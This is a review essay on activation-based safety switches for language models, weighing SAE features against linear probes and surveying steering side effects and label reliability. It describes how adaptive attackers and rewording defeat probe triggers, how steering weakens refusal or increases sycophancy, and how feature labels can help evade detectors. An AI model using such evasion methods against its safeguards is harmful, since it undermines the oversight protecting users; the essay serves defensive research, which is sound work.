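A conditional switch needs a trigger that detects harm in new kinds of prompt. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE features with ordinary linear probes for this purpose. They expected a few well-chosen features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a probe that uses the whole activation can more easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

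The researchers trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The test prompts included two jailbreaks that were not among the four used in training. Both sets also contained alarming text with a harmless task attached. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

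The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single SAE features did much worse. Combinations of about 5 to 20 features came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE failed to reconstruct some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's performance fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. Some of the evidence of harm in unfamiliar prompts is therefore in the reconstruction error, which clamping a feature does not change.

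Later work has given little reason to prefer SAE features as detectors. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares the two approaches across a wide range of datasets, and Smith and colleagues describe its results as broadly similar to theirs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. If the same happens in language models, an SAE may have no feature for the kind of harm a trigger needs to detect.

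These results don't contradict CC-Delta's success, because a detector must recognise harm, while a steering vector only has to push activations in a useful direction. CC-Delta also uses the SAE to remove parts of the difference that are specific to an attack's format, and its baseline is a simple average difference rather than a trained probe.

Linear probes have problems too. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) also reports AUROCs above 0.9 on held-out tests, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable trigger. Suppose harmless prompts score 1 to 3, harmful ones score 6 to 8, and the trigger fires above 4. If every score in a new dataset is 4 points higher, the AUROC is still perfect, but the trigger fires on every harmless prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that thresholds set on one dataset didn't carry over to another. On an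 independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Held-out attacks and adaptive attackers

A held-out attack is new to the switch, but its designer wasn't trying to defeat that switch. An adaptive attacker is trying to, and can change the prompt after each failure. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to prompt x. The two kinds of test then estimate different quantities:

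held-out failure rate = average of f(x) over a fixed set of prompts

adaptive failure rate = highest f(x) among the prompts an attacker can find

The average can be close to zero while the highest value is close to one. A larger fixed set gives a more precise estimate of the average, but it doesn't reproduce an attacker's search.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at its chosen threshold blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. The attack lowered the average probe score by 66 points. A conditional switch triggered by this probe would not have turned on for any of the attack prompts.

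Many favourable results come from tests on fixed collections of attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, found that linear probes performed about as well as fine-tuned classifiers, but compared them only on existing jailbreak data. O'Brien and colleagues' best result against optimised strings has a similar weakness, because the attack targeted the unsteered model.

A stronger test gives the attacker access to the defended model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), which studies a training method instead of a switch, trains a new attacking model from scratch against each defended model. It measures the attacker's success separately on the 15 harmful tasks it practised on and on 85 new ones. Comparing the two helps show whether the attacker found a general weakness or only learned its practice tasks.

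Russinovich tested CounterSteer against attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Replay of successful attacks that people had written for an earlier contest | 0 of 2,052 |
| Strings optimised with full knowledge of the vector | At most 2 of 52 |
| Repeated rewording, guided only by the model's replies | 3 of 18 |
| Adaptive attacks on the tool-use benchmark, two models | 17.5% and 18.8% |

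Without the defence, the adaptive attacks on the benchmark succeeded 67% and 73% of the time, so CounterSteer stopped most of them. But from the replay alone, we would have estimated a failure rate below about 0.15%, assuming the attacks were independent. The tests used different tasks and the rewording test was small, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, the attacker who knew nothing about the vector succeeded more often than the one who knew it exactly, perhaps because rewording a whole instruction gives an attacker more ways round the defence than adding an optimised string. Keeping the details of a switch secret may therefore give little protection if attackers can see the model's replies and try again.

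## What else changes when the switch is on?

Steering a model towards one behaviour often changes others, and general benchmarks can miss these changes. In some studies, steered models kept their general-knowledge scores but resisted fewer attacks, agreed with users too readily or gave different political answers. Most of this evidence concerns steering vectors or features unrelated to harm, so it is better evidence of what a safety switch might disturb than of how often it would do so.

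### Why steering has side effects

One cause is that directions overlap, because under the superposition hypothesis they are only almost perpendicular. A push of length α along a direction v therefore also changes the activation's component along another direction r:

(h + αv)·r − h·r = α(v·r)

Both directions have length one, so v·r is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation has a component greater than 5 along the refusal direction r, and a harmful request produces a component of 6. Adding 10 units along a direction for Portuguese whose cosine similarity to r is −0.2 lowers the component to 4, which is below the threshold, so the model writes in Portuguese and answers the harmful request.

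Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, applies the same reasoning to features in later layers. If d is the direction of the steered feature, a later feature j changes by roughly

Δuⱼ ≈ α(gⱼ·d)

where gⱼ is the gradient, which describes how feature j responds to small changes in the activation. A feature whose direction lines up with many of these gradients will disturb many later features.

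Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and found that statistics collected beforehand, such as how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is, helped predict its side effects, though the best predictor differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing features predicted to have smaller side effects reduced the disturbance to other features but didn't make the steering more consistent from one text to the next. The test used short pushes on Wikipedia text and measured only internal changes and next-token scores, so we can't tell from it which features would weaken refusal.

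A feature can also serve several computations, even if its direction doesn't overlap with any other feature's. For example, a feature for poisonous chemicals might help a model refuse to explain how to make a poison, and also help it tell a parent which cleaning products to keep apart. Turning the feature off would affect both. Yeo and colleagues found that turning down the harm features they studied also weakened the features that make the model refuse.

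Finally, a push large enough to change behaviour can move an activation outside the range that occurred in training. Training adjusts the later layers only on activations that real text produces, so it doesn't determine how those layers respond to other activations. The formula above also becomes unreliable, because it assumes a small push.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) measured how the effect of steering changes with its strength. They steered models in random directions and gave them one harmful request that the unsteered models refused. In Falcon3-7B, the share of harmful answers peaked at 3%, with pushes 0.75 times as long as the average activation, and then fell as the replies turned into nonsense. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share reached 18% with pushes twice as long as the average activation. These results fit the idea that large pushes produce unfamiliar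 activations, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

Given these causes, clamping a harm feature to zero would probably disturb a model less than holding a refusal feature high, because holding a feature high changes the model's activations at every token.

### Less over-refusal, weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods meant to reduce over-refusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In their main experiments, all five also included a step meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests. In four, the step was to include examples of those refusals in training. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computed one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, then removed from the first whatever it shared with the second.

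The table gives each unsteered score, followed by the range of changes across the five methods.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 (−0.08 to +0.03) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.62 (−0.29 to −0.01) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.49 (−0.08 to +0.02) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
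| Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 (−0.01 to 0.00) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

The switches mostly preserved general abilities. The only statistically significant losses came from one method, which reduced Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33. The switches also mostly preserved refusal of plain harmful requests, with the largest losses in the two Llama models. But safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by 0.19 to 0.30 from an already low 0.55, to as low as 0.25.

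In that model, the methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to weaken jailbreak resistance most. The relation was looser in Llama-3.2-3B, where partial orthogonalisation reduced over-refusal by 28 points and a trained vector reduced it by 16, but both lowered jailbreak resistance by 0.09.

To explain these losses, Goyal and Daumé plotted the models' activations in two dimensions. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that increases compliance with harmless requests would also act on harmful requests with jailbreaks. Training on plain harmful requests would give little protection, because their activations lie elsewhere. However, two groups can overlap in a two-dimensional plot and still be separate in the full activation space. The linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B separated harmful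 from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

These switches lower refusal, so the results apply to harm-suppressing switches only by analogy. Goyal and Daumé also did not test SAE features. The corresponding side effect of a safety switch would be refusing harmless requests with unusual wording.

### Harmless features can weaken refusal

In their larger experiment, Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B separately with each of 1,000 features from an SAE, adding a vector 0.75 times as long as the average activation. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the model refused without steering. With steering, it gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time on average, about as often as with random directions. Steering at this strength lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 1%.

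The features that weakened refusal most had harmless labels, such as "brand identity". In one example, a feature for Portuguese made the model reply in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a harmful request that it had refused before.

It is unclear how many features had this effect. Korznikov and colleagues write that 668 of the 1,000 produced harmful answers to at least five requests, and that the strongest did so for 49. They have also given a count of 353, with a maximum of 35. The lower count fits the 4.6% average better, because that average implies about 4,600 harmful answers in total, and 668 features with at least five each would account for at least 3,340 of them. The paper's conclusion gives a different average for SAE features, 11%, which would fit the higher count, so the paper seems to combine figures from two versions of the experiment. Even on the lower count,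 about a third of the features weakened refusal on at least 5% of the requests.

A feature that broke refusal on a request from one category of harm was often barely more likely than an average feature to break it on a request from another. This makes screening difficult. A feature that breaks refusal on 5% of harmful requests has about a 36% chance of going undetected in a test with 20 independent requests.

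Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent replies as safe, so broken text doesn't explain the result. People who checked the judge model's verdicts of harm agreed with 94% of them. But the SAE results come from one layer of one model, and the researchers amplified arbitrary features rather than ones chosen to prevent harm. Amplifying a refusal feature should usually make refusal more likely, even if it also disturbs other behaviour.

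A safety switch could raise a model's overall refusal rate but cause it to answer a few harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests without the switch and 90 with it. The switch may have added 30 refusals and removed none, or added 35 and removed five. Only comparing the results for each request would show which happened, and most studies of safety switches report only averages.

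Ordinary steering vectors can have the same side effect. *Steering Externalities* (2026) studied vectors built from harmless data to make a model more compliant or make it write in JSON, a standard data format. It reports that these vectors weakened refusal and made jailbreaks substantially more successful. They made the model less likely to begin with the words that normally open a refusal and moved its activations on harmful prompts closer to those on harmless ones.

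### How much does overlap with the refusal direction explain?

The best evidence that overlap matters is *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* by Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026). They built vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy (agreeing with users uncritically), openness and self-awareness, and tested them in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were usually below 15 points on plain harmful prompts but often above 30 with simple jailbreaks.

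The meaning of a behaviour was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect attacks. Steering towards openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful.

Cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. Under one kind of attack, the correlation between this similarity and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Vectors that pointed towards refusal made the models safer, and those that pointed away made them less safe. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relation. The reported statistics imply that each correlation is based on only about nine vectors.

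The same overlap also affected how often the models refused harmless requests. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which pointed towards refusal, sharply increased over-refusal in the Qwen models. The self-awareness vector, which pointed away from refusal, reduced over-refusal. A switch that pushes a model towards refusal would therefore probably block more harmless requests too, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they raised a refusal feature.

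To test whether overlap causes the change in safety, Li and colleagues used projection to remove each vector's component along the refusal direction before steering with it. This typically shrank the average effect on attack success by only 15% to 25%. Overlap with a single refusal direction therefore predicts the effect very well but accounts for only a minority of it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, so a vector with one removed can still affect the others. They also note that later layers may recreate the removed component.

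Korznikov and colleagues found even less support for overlap with a single direction. The SAE features that weakened refusal in their tests had cosine similarities close to zero with a known refusal direction. Rescaling may partly explain why these features weakened refusal. When a model rescales an activation after a push of this strength at right angles to it, the original content shrinks to 80% of its size. But rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because it would cause the same shrinkage for every feature at that strength, and different features broke refusal on different requests.

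Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. Under one attack, steering changed the success rate by an average of 1.4 points in the 3B Qwen model, 13.5 in the 7B and 20.6 in the 14B, but 12.7 in the 32B. Under another attack, the change continued to grow, reaching 17.9 points in the 32B model. Sensitivity clearly increases up to 14B in this family, but the two attacks show different trends from 14B to 32B.

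### Effects on social behaviour, morality and politics

Refusal is only one of the behaviours that steering can change by accident. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark later published at ICML 2026, steered three models to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. They then measured the effects on 18 datasets. They call unintended change entanglement and calculate it as

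entanglement = √(average of squared changes on the other datasets)

Squaring gives more weight to large changes. If four scores change by 0, 0, 0 and 20 points, the entanglement is 10, although the average change is 5. Squaring also counts improvements and losses alike, so a high value means that steering altered other behaviours, not necessarily that it made them worse.

Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation, and for moral and political judgements. In these areas it exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% in the other two models. It stayed below 2% for reasoning in every case. In the worst individual results, social behaviour deteriorated by 76% and accuracy on commonsense moral questions fell by 26%. Vectors meant to reduce hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the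 left, depending on the model.

Some of these effects persisted when a trigger restricted the steering to relevant prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still left the model partly jailbroken, more biased and less accurate on moral questions. Conditional steering usually had smaller side effects than unrestricted steering, but it worked poorly for bias because those prompts resembled ordinary ones, so the trigger fired too often.

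Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the cause but stress that their experiments don't establish this. They also didn't test vectors that raise refusal, saying these are known to make a model refuse everything. That overstates the problem, since the mildest Llama setting that O'Brien and colleagues tested raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13 points and of harmless ones by about 4. There is little data on how a switch like that affects sycophancy or moral judgement.

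Anthropic had already seen side effects of this kind in 2024, when it steered features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Moderate steering could change the model's bias scores without much loss of general ability, but stronger steering damaged that ability. Some features also affected kinds of bias that their labels didn't mention.

### Why general benchmarks miss these effects

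There is evidence that steering can leave general abilities almost intact. Goyal and Daumé found few significant losses, Korznikov and colleagues measured a loss of less than 1% on MMLU, and reasoning barely changed in *SteeringSafety*. The heavy losses O'Brien and colleagues measured in Phi-3 Mini are therefore not inevitable. But none of these results rules out the other side effects.

MMLU and GSM8K contain few requests that a model should refuse, so a change in refusal hardly affects their scores. They also don't measure whether a model flatters its users. A benchmark score changes only if the effect of steering is large enough to alter an answer. The table shows a made-up model in which steering reduces every margin by 2 units. The margin is how strongly the model prefers the correct response to the alternative.

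| Prompt | Margin before | Margin after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge question | 6 | 4 | Still correct |
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 3 | Still refuses |
| Harmful request with a jailbreak | 1 | −1 | Answers |

The steering affects all three prompts equally, but the effect is visible only on the jailbreak. This would produce the pattern Goyal and Daumé found, in which scores on MMLU and plain harmful requests mostly held steady while resistance to jailbreaks fell. With a switch that raises refusal, the effect would be visible on a harmless request that the model nearly refuses already, such as one containing alarming words.

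A low starting score can hide damage too. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.29 on MMLU, barely above guessing, so its score had little room to drop. The measured damage also depends on the benchmark. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, the mildest setting of the switch reduced instruction-following ability more than MMLU accuracy.

Researchers also often choose the strength of steering to preserve general performance. Korznikov and colleagues chose strengths at which MMLU accuracy hardly fell. In their standard setting, Siu and colleagues discarded any vector that changed the model's next-token predictions too much on ordinary instructions, and removing this filter often more than doubled entanglement. A good score on general tasks is therefore partly a result of this selection, and provides little independent evidence that the model's other behaviour is unchanged.

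## Does a feature's label say what the feature does?

A feature's label usually describes the texts on which the feature is active, but a safety switch depends on what the model does when someone changes the feature. A label can be accurate about the texts and still be a poor guide to that effect. It can also be too broad, covering some cases in which the feature stays inactive.

### Input scores and output scores

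Some features mainly reflect what the model has read, and others mainly affect what it will write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov measure these two roles separately. A feature's input score is high if it captures a clear pattern in the text that activates it. Its output score is high if steering with it changes the model's output in a way a person can recognise. Features rarely score high on both, according to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary of the result.

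Most labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, so a search through labels tends to find features with high input scores. Suppose a feature labelled "poisons" has an input score of 0.9 and an output score of 0.1. It might be good at detecting text about poisons, but changing it would have little effect on the model's replies. Another feature might have these scores reversed. Turning it up would make the model refuse, but a researcher who searched the labels for "refusal" would not find it, because the texts that activate it would seem unrelated to refusal.

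A high output score is enough for a switch that raises refusal. A switch that lowers a harm feature also requires that the feature be active on harmful requests and that the model depend on it for harmful answers. The output score doesn't measure either condition.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar gap between explanation and effect in individual neurons. It tested explanations by intervening on the neurons, and even high-confidence explanations were poor predictors of the neurons' effects.

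### Splitting and absorption

*A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes two ways an SAE can divide up a concept. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace one broad one, so "harm" might become "poisons", "weapons" and "fraud". A switch that clamps only one of these misses the rest, but a reader can see the gap from the labels. In feature absorption, the broad feature still exists but stays inactive on some of its cases because a narrower feature represents them instead. The broad feature may still be labelled "harm", and a reader can't tell from that label that it has exceptions.

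Absorption happens because training penalises an SAE for total feature activity. Consider an invented activation with two numbers, the first for harm in general and the second for poisons. A request about poison gives (3, 2). The SAE could represent it in either of these ways:

- **Without absorption:** the harm feature has the value 3 and the poison feature has the value 2, for a total of 5.
- **With absorption:** the poison feature's direction becomes (0.83, 0.55), which already includes some harm. This feature alone has the value 3.6, and the harm feature is zero.

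Both reconstruct the activation, since 3.6 × (0.83, 0.55) is about (3, 2), but absorption has the lower penalty. A switch that clamps the harm feature to zero would then work on a weapons request, changing (3, 0) to (0, 0). On the poison request, the harm feature is already zero, so clamping it leaves the activation at (3, 2). Projecting out the harm direction would give (0, 2), so the switch fails because the harm feature is inactive on this request, not because its direction is wrong.

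Reading the passages that activate the harm feature most strongly wouldn't reveal which harmful requests it misses, because those passages would all be about harm. A researcher would have to run a varied list of harmful requests and look for those that don't activate the feature. The result would apply only to that SAE. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found no basic set of features that is independent of an SAE's size, so a larger SAE for the same layer may divide up harm differently.

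### The same feature at different strengths

A feature can also have different effects at different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered a single feature, three features together or a random direction, and varied the strength of each. They call the full set of combinations a steering grid. The usual check on a label tests one feature at one typical strength, so it covers only one cell of this grid.

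The researchers studied the models' answers to open questions about themselves, such as what fascinates them. Each model used a narrow vocabulary in these answers. For example, 82% of Qwen's answers contained at least one of eight words such as "consciousness" and "existence", compared with 0.3% of its answers to practical requests, such as those for recipes. The researchers ranked features by how much more active they were on answers containing these words, then labelled each feature based on the answers that activated it most.

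One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model denied having personal thoughts or emotions. The researchers asked the model eight questions about its identity, 12 times each, at five strengths.

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Replies flagged as broken | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

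Suppressing the feature removes the disclaimers, which fits its label (left half of the table). If the label were accurate, turning the feature up should have kept them, but at +500 the model instead adopted a contemplative voice (right half). In one reply it called itself "deep in contemplation and introspection". Introspective words rose from 0.6 to 15.2 per 100 words.

Most of this contemplative text was damaged, although the standard detector flagged none of it. Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 repeated no five-word phrase and had reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. This is good evidence that the label does not describe the feature's effect at +500, but weaker evidence that the feature has a second coherent meaning.

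Gemma's text was cleaner. Its best-matching feature had a similar label, and suppressing it at a strength of −200 reduced the share of replies with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, out of 36 replies. The share using a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, and 89% of the replies were intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, but the 61% of replies that still had a disclaimer must also have used the "we" voice. The fall in disclaimers is expected from the label, but the rise of the "we" voice is not.

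Two other Qwen features show why the text needs checking. Turning up a feature labelled as humans creating art raised the share of replies with philosophical words from 50% to 99% at +500, and the share fell slightly at +1,000. Turning up a feature labelled "metaphysical questions" cut the share from 49% to 1% at +1,000, but 89% of those replies were broken, so the drop is not good evidence of a change in meaning.

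How often a feature changes its effect in this way is unknown. The researchers applied a rule fixed in advance to the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, using 12,000 replies. The rule flagged one feature, which they rejected after reading the text. But it failed to flag the disclaimer feature, and at strengths high enough to change Qwen's style, the text had usually already deteriorated, so the search could easily have missed real cases.

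A feature used as a safety switch needs testing at the exact strength the operator will use and at nearby strengths, because a refusal feature that works at one setting may produce something other than refusal at a higher one. He and colleagues found that refusals rose and then fell almost to zero as the strength increased.

### Harmless alone, damaging together

Many switches clamp several features at once, and testing each feature separately may not reveal what they do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder. With any one of them suppressed at −500, the model could still write recipes, explain car engines and give instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing all three broke these tasks, which are unrelated to the labels. The recipe kept its headings and layout but had meaningless codes in place of content,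 and the engine explanation repeated a single phrase.

The researchers suggest that the model can rely on the other two features when one is missing, but has nothing to fall back on when all three are. A simpler possibility is that three pushes add up to a bigger one. If three directions have length one, the length of their sum is

√(3 + 2 × (sum of the three pairwise cosine similarities))

The pairwise cosines between the three features' directions were −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the sum of their unit vectors has a length of about 1.91. Steering all three at −500 therefore adds a vector of length about 955, nearly twice the 500 for one feature.

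To allow for this, the researchers steered the philosophy feature alone at −1,000. Codes appeared in 1 of 90 replies, compared with 7 of 72 when all three features were steered together. The difference is large, but the uncertainty ranges slightly overlap. The researchers also suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for combined length and active on practical text. None of the 360 replies contained the codes, but the standard detector flagged 8% to 54% of replies, depending on the set, compared with 4% for the original three. Suppressing three features at this strength damages text in general, but of these sets, only the original produced the codes.

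### Are feature directions worse than random ones?

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then steered Qwen in 50 random directions of about the same length. The codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 replies, or 0.25%, compared with 9.7% for the three features. Three of the six were false alarms, so the true rate for random directions was probably lower.

The headline comparison covers one kind of damage, broken text, as measured by the standard detector. On that measure, random directions did worse than the features in Qwen, but the other two models gave mostly different results. The table compares pushes of roughly equal size. The Qwen rows cover all six test prompts, and the other models' rows cover the three practical tasks.

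| Model and measure | Three features | One feature | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, suppression, codes | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Qwen, suppression, standard detector | 4.2% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Gemma, amplification, standard detector | 58.3% | – | 1.7% |
| Llama, suppression, standard detector | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Llama, amplification, standard detector | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

The Gemma result and the Llama suppression result are better evidence than the Qwen codes that the direction of a push matters as well as its size. In the Llama amplification test, where the detector found almost nothing, lexical diversity fell to 0.42 of normal with three features, 0.79 with one and 0.94 with random directions. Llama's SAE is the only one of the three trained on the assistant version of the model, so a mismatch between SAE and model can't explain the Llama results. However, suppressing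 one Llama feature with an equally large push did about as much damage as suppressing three, so most of the effect of combining features in that test came from the larger push.

These tests are small. The models have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the main comparisons use the same six prompts. Of the seven Qwen replies with codes, four came from the recipe prompt and two from the tyre prompt, which both require a rigid format. Even the less damaged Qwen replies had lost about a third of their lexical diversity. The labels came from the models' own answers, whereas large labelling projects use a broad collection of text, which might have revealed the contemplative side of the disclaimer feature. None of the features concerned harmful content. The study shows that a label backed by one successful steering test can be incomplete, but it can't show how many harm or refusal features have the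 same problem.

### Deleting a feature or rewriting the text

A more favourable result for labels comes from *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that detect AI-written text from the SAE features active in a document. They compared two ways of removing a feature. In the first, they set the feature to zero inside the classifier. In the second, they gave the feature's label to a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and asked it to rewrite the document to remove only what the label described. If the label were accurate and the rewriting precise, both methods would change the classifier's score by the same amount.

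The researchers sampled 500 human-written and 500 AI-generated documents from each of two collections, academic peer reviews and general English texts. For each collection, the table gives the range over six versions of the detector. The rank correlation is 1 if both methods put the features in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Result | Peer reviews | General texts |
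|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two methods | 0.69–0.81 | 0.36–0.62 |
| Features for which both moved the score the same way | 89–99% | 60–81% |
| Average change in the targeted feature after rewriting | 0.41–0.74 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Average change in other features after rewriting | 0.07–0.19 | 0.12–0.27 |

The labels were a good guide to what the features did on peer reviews, but on general texts the two methods moved the score in opposite directions for a fifth to two-fifths of the features. Some of this disagreement may come from the rewriting, which in one version changed the other features almost as much (0.22 on average) as the feature it was meant to remove (0.25).

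Labels that matched a feature's activity more closely also predicted its effect better. Dugan and colleagues scored each label by having a model use it to predict how active the feature would be on 50 documents. Keeping only features whose labels scored above 0.7 raised the correlation in all six comparisons, for example from 0.69 to 0.80.

A safety switch is a harder case, because this classifier connects activity directly to effect. Its score is a weighted sum of feature values:

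score = b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

In the detector, setting feature i to zero removes βᵢzᵢ regardless of the other features. In a language model, a change to one feature passes through many later layers and affects every token that follows, so an accurate description of when a feature is active reveals much less about its effect. Many of the detector's best features were also concrete, such as the word "thorough" or an opening square bracket, which a rewriter can remove more cleanly than a harmful intention.

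Labels were also often too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the test documents always contain the two words together, the label "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of a subset of their features had almost perfect labels, and the rest had labels that covered cases where the feature was inactive. A harm feature with such a label would be inactive on some of the harmful text that the label covers.

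Accurate labels can also help someone evade a detector. The researchers gave the rewriting model the labels of the features that marked a document as AI-written. When they repeated this three times, 60% to 100% of the documents passed as human, compared with at most 8.7% when they only asked the model to make the text sound more human. An attacker who knew the labels of the features that trigger a conditional switch might be able to reword requests in the same way to avoid triggering it.

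### Labels based on effects

If labels based on activating texts are unreliable, researchers can instead label a feature by its effect on output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) does this and reports that descriptions based on inputs fail to capture causal effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) scores labels by intervening on the features, and finds useful features that activity-based scores miss. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's material, two labellers who worked blind from steered text described a contemplative framing applied to any topic, a pattern that neither labeller of the unsteered text mentioned.

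Labelling a feature by its effects suits switches that raise refusal. O'Brien and colleagues in effect did this when they chose their refusal feature by counting refusals. But such a label holds only for the steering strengths and prompts the labeller tried. For example, the label for the Qwen disclaimer feature would be "contemplation" at +500 and something else at −1,000.

A label can also be correct but leave out the effect that matters most. A labeller who looked at the output of Korznikov and colleagues' Portuguese feature would have confirmed its label, and only a safety test would have shown that the feature also weakened refusal. Even with a correct label, an operator using a switch that lowers a harm feature would have to find out which harmful requests don't activate the feature.

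### Would neurons be easier to label?

The problems of splitting and absorption come from the SAE, so another reply is to do without one. A neuron is a single unit in the MLP part of a layer, and each neuron writes along its own fixed direction. With aᵢ for the activity of neuron i and oᵢ for its direction, the MLP's output is exactly

MLP(x̃) = b + a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + …

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts, but two works from 2026 question how serious that obstacle is. In one of them, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as an SAE does. They use these neurons to trace how a model computes its output, which avoids the reconstruction error of an SAE.

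Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a bolder claim in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The newsletter thezvi quotes his preliminary estimates for the "poles" of neurons in Qwen3-32B, apparently meaning their positive and negative activity. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

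Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things have a common theme that earlier researchers missed. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects V shapes. Other neurons start with one pattern and come to respond to related ones. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together.

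According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee they fully understand a neuron, since a neuron with an innocent meaning might combine with another to contribute to something dangerous. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

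If his estimates hold up, an operator could clamp neurons directly. SAE absorption would then not cause the switch to miss anything, and none of that MLP's output would be left in an error term, though the switch could still miss harmful content written by other parts of the model. But a neuron with one main job can also have secondary ones, and clamping it would affect those as well. Suppressing the "do it yourself" neuron, for example, might also disturb unrelated words containing "iy".

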